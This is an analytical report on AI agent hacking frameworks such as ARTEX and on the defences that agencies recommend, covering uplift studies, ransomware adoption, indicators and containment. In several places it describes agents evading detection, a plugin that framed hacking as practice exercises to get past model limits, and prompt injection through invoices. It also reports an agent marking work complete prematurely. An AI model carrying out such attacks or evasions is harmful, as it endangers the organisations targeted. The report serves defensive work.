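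Access to AI had little effect on whether people completed a full attack, and the differences were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among more technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this could be due to chance.

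In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the first study had struggled for up to eight hours with the harder challenges. The instructions to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

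The second study is strong evidence that an agent can supply the technical skill for such challenges, but weaker evidence about what novices could do with one, because the researchers ran Claude Code themselves. A beginner would also have to choose a target, recognize a false report of success, avoid being identified and find a way to profit. Because the study used both newer models and an agent, it can't show which made the difference.

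*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a beginner using an AI hacking framework. The framework made it easier to get started by giving the beginner an overview and a structure for the work. But the study covered only this one student, who had about six years' experience running computer systems and co-wrote the paper.

### Working without human help

Current models can carry out long attacks by themselves on networks researchers have built for them. Booz Allen's models chose their own commands, and some went from an initial foothold to controlling the whole Windows domain.

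An agent that works independently can still make bad decisions. On the university network, Codex marked its work complete in under 20 minutes, which was hardly enough time to examine most of the 8,000 machines properly. In the Baldur Security test that Landymore describes, ARTEX attacked its own machine. An operator can leave such an agent unsupervised if failures have little consequence and there are plenty of other targets, but has more reason to supervise it when there is one valuable target and the attack must avoid detection.

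### New techniques

Agencies say attackers who use these frameworks still rely on known techniques, and controlled tests give only limited reason to expect otherwise. Booz Allen asked models to find a real, previously unknown flaw in a large piece of software. Only Claude Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored zero on the part of the index that measures this kind of research.

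*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated attacks, gives a somewhat stronger result. The leading systems found weaknesses that were not part of the test and altered their attack code to get past defences on the target machines, so the best models can produce new attacks, at least in a laboratory. Attackers may soon be able to download similar models. AISI found in 2025 that models with published weights trailed the leading ones by six to ten months, and later measured a smaller gap.

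### The missing ransomware groups

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. On 22 November, BushidoToken (2026) observed in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* that leading groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida were "conspicuously absent" among the users of AI attack frameworks. This suggests that the frameworks do not greatly help every attacker, since the most successful criminals should have adopted them quickly if they did. Smaller groups were experimenting, sometimes carelessly. One called WhiteArmor ran ARTEX on the same server infrastructure as its public website.

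BushidoToken, a threat analyst who tracks ransomware daily, thinks the large groups are making a rational business decision. Their affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom, already have methods that work. They also usually buy access to a company from a broker, so they have less need for ARTEX, which is best at finding a way in. Once inside, they have to avoid detection by security teams that watch the network day and night, and an unpredictable agent could cost them a seven-figure payment.

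The point about brokers is convincing, but it applies only to the groups' own servers. A broker could use ARTEX to break into a company and sell the access to an Akira affiliate, who might never know ARTEX was involved. BushidoToken does not mention such a case, and investigators would struggle to recognize one.

The risk of detection is harder to judge. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in March that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes. But when AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. An affiliate using a noisy agent might go undetected at a poorly monitored company, but not at the large companies that pay the biggest ransoms.

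BushidoToken also argues that relying on AI models creates problems for attackers, because commercial providers can log their requests and close their accounts, and Russian-speaking groups have trouble importing the hardware to run good models themselves. The cost of using the models seems a weaker objection. An affiliate of the ransomware groups INC and TheGentlemen spent $23,900 on model access for Phantom, a framework with tools for every stage of an attack up to negotiating the ransom. That is less than 3% of a $1 million ransom payment.

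In the other known case, an affiliate of INC and Lynx spent $4,500 using CyberStrikeAI to attack firewalls. The affiliate then reportedly used it against the victims' Windows domains and the servers that host their virtual machines. This fits awkwardly with BushidoToken's claim that frameworks currently offer little help at this stage of an attack, though the article does not report how well the attacks went. Both affiliates worked for established groups that had each listed more than 1,000 victims.

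The large groups may also be using AI where victims can't see it. BushidoToken thinks they probably run models privately to write tools and phishing messages or sort stolen documents. Sophos, a security company, found partly AI-generated scripts on a device, along with a laboratory for repeatedly testing malware against three companies' security products. The attacker's software for exploring Windows networks chose from a fixed list of actions and did not use an LLM to reason. A victim would see only the finished tools. Such use could make the groups more dangerous, but it would be consistent with BushidoToken's observation that they avoid the frameworks.

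The absence could instead reflect a delay. ARTEX had been public for less than four months when BushidoToken wrote, and investigators often need months to publish a case. A group with a profitable routine may also wait for others to find the faults in a new tool. Delay is a weaker explanation for CyberStrikeAI, which attackers were already using by March. If delay is the main reason, investigators should start finding these frameworks in attacks by Akira or Qilin during 2027.

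## Official warnings and detection studies: what defenders are told to do

Agencies in the United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued warnings about AI attack frameworks between 13 November and 5 December 2026. Attackers had used the frameworks enough to prompt the warnings, though the large ransomware groups may be avoiding them. Most of the agencies' advice is older than ARTEX, because they think the frameworks exploit weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix. Researchers have tested very little of this advice against ARTEX.

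### Where the FBI's figures come from

The FBI's alert of 13 November uses numbered notes to give sources for most of its best-known figures, including the intrusions that took under three hours, the 67,000 people affected in South Korea, the 2,250 ConnectWise tenants and the 1,600 exposed consoles. The claim that people with minimal expertise can run sophisticated campaigns has two notes. The notes cite outside sources, most of them apparently security companies, so the FBI's use of these figures does not independently confirm them.

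The alert's table of observed ARTEX activity has no notes, and some of it may come from the FBI's own cases. But at least one entry probably describes an incident covered in published research. The FBI mentions an intruder who listed over 110,000 entries in a network's directory, and Tracebit gives the same number for an intrusion that Google described.

Only Microsoft timed the intrusions that took under three hours. The FBI repeated its figure, Tracebit cited the FBI, and CISA recommended the FBI's alert to its readers, which can make one measurement look like several.

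By 5 December the FBI had more evidence of its own, and it says the details in its second notice come from reports made to the bureau and from its investigations. The notice also describes login-testing scripts stored on attackers' servers, which suggests that somebody had seen inside those servers. The technical section does not give the number of attacks covered, so it is better evidence of attackers' methods than of how often they use them.

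The December notice has "Super Intelligence" in its title, the term the executive order requires for ordinary AI. CISA's alert also uses it. Canada contributed to that alert, but its own warning about the same kind of software refers to "AI-enabled tools".

### What the other agencies saw

CISA's alert of 30 November draws on incidents the agency had responded to. If CISA is right that attackers are using old techniques at greater speed and scale, a company does not need a separate defence for each framework, because a fix that keeps out ARTEX will also keep out Cairn or a human attacker. But the company can no longer count on attackers being too busy to find its more obscure weaknesses.

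Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached a similar conclusion on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked increase in these attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses were new. It said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency knows these incidents well, but outsiders can't check its judgement without figures. Prevention can still be hard, because a company may have thousands of keys and services to track. The NCSC warned that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

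*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes a more alarming warning from Italy's cybersecurity agency. The agency had observed attacks with DeepSeek Harness, another program for running AI agents, and a plugin that told the model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises. One agent assigned tasks to five others and reviewed their results. Together they compromised many systems within hours and used the first machine they entered to reach others with no direct internet connection. This is stronger evidence of automated lateral movement than the FBI's table, which lists only blocked attempts. The agency also said the agents worked without human help, though its basis for that claim is unclear.

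The Italian and British agencies seem to disagree about what the frameworks add. Italy's says they give less experienced attackers a power and reach that traditional hacking rarely achieves, while Britain's says they provide no capability that a typical attacker would lack. Both can be right if the techniques are old but beginners could not previously have carried them out alone. Beginners still seem to need help. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray is watching for criminals to start selling ready-made services, which would remove much of that need.

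Switzerland gave the most specific numbers. The Swiss NCSC wrote in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* on 24 November that AI agents had led to a successful break-in in every attack it knew of. The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026), published two days later, gives a lower success rate of about four in five. Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, and Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*, apparently counts two successes among those three. If so, and if four of the five attacks succeeded, both attacks on the other targets did too.

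Neither 100% nor 80% is a good estimate of how often attacks by AI agents succeed. Organizations have more reason to report a break-in than a failed attempt, and may never learn that an AI agent was behind the failed one. Since 2025, Swiss law has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, which may explain why these operators make up three of the five cases.

The Hacker News reports that the Swiss agency also said the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. This fits the growth in ARTEX consoles, but a reachable agent is not necessarily attacking anyone.

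More reporting would make such numbers more useful. Zurier describes Countershift, an FBI campaign that asks organizations to prepare for attacks and report possible intrusions quickly. If it works, reported attacks will rise even if actual attacks do not.

Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, warned the public of a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous hacking becomes cheap. Prices are already low. One four-day campaign in Check Point's databases probably cost less than $10, but it stole nothing, so cheap attacks could multiply much faster than successful ones.

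The American, British, Swiss and Italian agencies each had their own incidents to draw on, and all describe attacks that have become faster or more numerous. Their agreement is better evidence than several reports repeating Microsoft's three-hour figure, but their accounts are not fully independent, because the agencies share information and have presumably read the same company reports.

### Why lists of addresses and file hashes go out of date

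The FBI published about 100 IP addresses with its December notice. Even if all of them had belonged to ARTEX consoles, they would be only about 1% of the 8,427 addresses in Validin's records.

Attackers can also change addresses faster than agencies can publish them. According to The Hacker News, the ReversingLabs researchers who studied 184 builds of ARTEX found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. The agents also changed their user agent, the label a program sends to a website to identify itself, with each burst of password guesses. A rule that blocks one label may therefore miss the next burst. The Hacker News does not report how many of the 184 builds behaved this way.

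The FBI has seen user agents that contain the word "artex", so an alert on that word can catch careless operators. Others contain reassuring words such as "authorized", which defenders should not trust because anyone can put them in a user agent.

Cloud companies also assign the same address to one customer after another, so the FBI advises organizations to investigate an address before blocking it. A company that blocks the whole list automatically might cut off a supplier that now rents one of the attacker's old addresses, while the attacker continues from somewhere else.

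Defenders can't rely on file hashes to detect ARTEX itself, because its program file stays on the attacker's server. Hashes can still identify known remote-control programs that attackers leave behind. But the Italian agency saw agents write malicious code during an attack, and defenders can't list the hashes of those new files in advance.

Old indicators remain useful for searching old logs. Suppose a hospital learns in December that an attacker used a certain address between 10 and 20 October. If the hospital's logs show a successful login from that address on 14 October, it should find out what that visitor did, even if someone else has the address now. The search works only if the hospital kept its logs and the intruder could not alter them, which is why CISA recommends storing them on a separate, protected system.

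### Behaviour that carries over between forks

Agents' behaviour is usually harder to change than their addresses. The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an AI agent. The Hacker News adds login attempts spaced exactly one second apart.

Some of these signs will probably last longer than others. A developer could easily make the timing of logins less regular. Bursts of requests are harder to eliminate, because an operator who slows the agents down loses much of the advantage of using them. Defenders can also expect any framework to try stolen credentials, usually soon after finding them, because an intruder gains little from credentials without using them. The British NCSC says that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that future ones may be stealthier.

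Harmless software can produce the same signs. Backup programs log in at regular intervals, and a company's own AI agents may retry failed requests within seconds. Combinations of signs are more informative. A monitoring program may log in to one account every second, but harmless software is much less likely to try a different employee's account each time.

An attack that triggers many alerts can still succeed before anyone understands them. Tracebit cites a case from Google in which an ARTEX agent generated 240 log events while trying to go from database access to control of the server. A small security team might take longer to sort through those events than the agent takes to finish.

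Canaries make it easier to separate attacks from legitimate activity, because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. ARTEX touched at least one canary in every Tracebit run that included them. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes with five of the six models. With the sixth, GPT-6 Astra, it was 12 minutes and 36 seconds, but none of the GPT-6 Astra runs reached an objective.

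This test is the best published measurement of a defence against ARTEX, although it comes from a company that sells decoys. Yet CISA's alert does not mention decoys. All 59 runs were attacks, so the test does not measure how often employees or harmless programs would set off the same alarms.

### Closing the ways in

Switzerland's cyber chief, quoted by Constantin, says that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. If flaws include leaked passwords and careless suppliers, most of the official advice is about reducing them. CISA gives no figures for how well any of its recommendations work, so the support for them comes mainly from experience and knowledge of how the attacks operate.

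CISA's first recommendation is to expose fewer systems to the internet. The FBI tells organizations to list everything they expose, including supplier portals and old services. This advice is sound even without a trial, since attackers cannot directly attack a machine they cannot reach. But the Italian agency saw agents use an exposed machine to reach others that were not exposed, so CISA also recommends dividing networks into separate parts.

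The Swiss agency wants organizations to install critical security updates within 24 hours. This could help even against intrusions that can take less than three hours, because the 24 hours presumably run from the release of an update, and an attacker may not try the flaw until days later.

The FBI also advises companies to give priority to faults that lie on a path to important systems. Many companies fix faults in order of severity, but an agent can combine several minor ones. Suppose a website reveals employees' usernames, its login page allows unlimited password guesses, and an ordinary employee's account can appoint administrators. Each fault might be rated minor, but together they could give an attacker control. Fixing any one of the three would block this path.

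CISA also recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A fake login page can steal both the password and the code. A phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only with the genuine website, so a fake page can't collect what an attacker needs to log in.

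Evidence for this advice predates ARTEX. In a study Google published in 2019, none of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Requiring a security key would also have made Storm-0940's password guessing much less useful, because a correct password would not have been enough to log in. It would not protect a web service that never asks for a login, and it would not have stopped the attackers from using stolen application credentials at ConnectWise.

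Companies often let credentials like these, which belong to programs instead of people, stay valid for years. The FBI recommends replacing them with tokens that expire quickly and permit only a specific task. If a programmer accidentally publishes a token that lasts an hour, an attacker who finds it the next day can't use it.

Short token lifetimes help less against an intruder who gets a fresh token and moves fast. At their peak rate in the ConnectWise case, the attackers could try every tenant in less than a minute. Narrow permissions matter more here because they limit what the intruder can do after signing in.

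Attackers can also exploit companies' own AI tools. A tool that reads invoices or customer emails may follow instructions hidden in them, much as a target's files can mislead ARTEX. The FBI says no such tool should be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

### How quickly containment has to work

Containment means stopping an intruder from getting further, for example by locking a stolen account or disconnecting a machine. The FBI and CISA differ on how much of it to automate. The FBI wants core actions to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. CISA tells organizations to authorize people in advance to take preapproved, tested actions without waiting for a manager's permission. This still requires someone to be available to see the alert.

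Google's investigators saw one attacker get from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and once in 15 minutes, according to Tracebit. Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's network with a stolen password at 2:00 a.m., and an alert appears five minutes later. Locking the account would be early or late by these amounts:

| Response | Account locked | If deep access takes four hours | If deep access takes 15 minutes |
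|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 1 minute after the alert | 2:06 | 3 hours 54 minutes early | 9 minutes early |
| On-call employee, 30 minutes after the alert | 2:35 | 3 hours 25 minutes early | 20 minutes late |
| Morning shift, 4 hours after the alert | 6:05 | 5 minutes late | 3 hours 50 minutes late |

Huntress recorded the intruder running about 270 commands an hour. At that pace, the intruder could run about 1,080 commands between the alert and the morning shift's response, but only four or five before an automatic response.

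The example assumes an alert within five minutes, which is realistic for a network with decoys like Tracebit's but probably optimistic for many others. If the alert took an hour, even instant containment would be too late for the 15-minute intrusion. Locking one account may also achieve little if the intruder has already added credentials elsewhere, as intruders did in some of the ConnectWise customers' tenants.

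Tracebit's results suggest defenders have a similar amount of time to respond. In the 11 runs that reached an objective despite the traps, the median time to the first objective ranged from about 12 to 48 minutes, depending on the model. An employee who acted half an hour after an alert would have been too late for some of these runs. This supports the FBI's argument for speed, but no published test shows how many real ARTEX intrusions automatic containment would stop.

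David Chismon of the British NCSC has warned that autonomous AI-powered defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. This does not necessarily contradict the FBI, because automatic containment does not need AI. A company could use a fixed rule that disables any account that accesses a decoy. This is less flexible than an AI system, but staff can test the rule and know in advance what it will do.

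### What automatic containment costs when it misfires

Automatic containment can lock out employees and stop software that a company depends on. There are no good public figures on how often this happens. Even a very accurate rule can cause many false alarms. Suppose a company's programs sign in 200,000 times a day and a rule wrongly blocks one in every 100,000 harmless sign-ins. It would block about two a day, or 730 a year. If the company had one real intrusion a year, more than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

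Those mistakes may still be acceptable if they are easy to reverse. An employee whose laptop is disconnected by mistake might lose an hour's work. Disconnecting a hospital's laboratory system could delay treatment, so the hospital might reasonably accept a slower response from a person who knows what depends on that system.

Detection rules based on the FBI's signs of an AI agent could misfire more often as companies adopt their own agents, which already set off many of CrowdStrike's alerts. An attacker who works out the rules could also trigger them deliberately, so that the company's defences act against its own staff.

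Containment disrupts services even when it is justified. ConnectWise's decision to shut down Cloud Backup left thousands of partners without the service for days. Otto reports that the Canadian government, after also discovering AI agent activity, said it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed security updates. In a planned outage like that, officials can choose which services to interrupt and warn the people who use them. Automatic containment gives no warning, so CISA's advice to test containment actions beforehand is especially important for a company that follows the FBI's advice to automate them.
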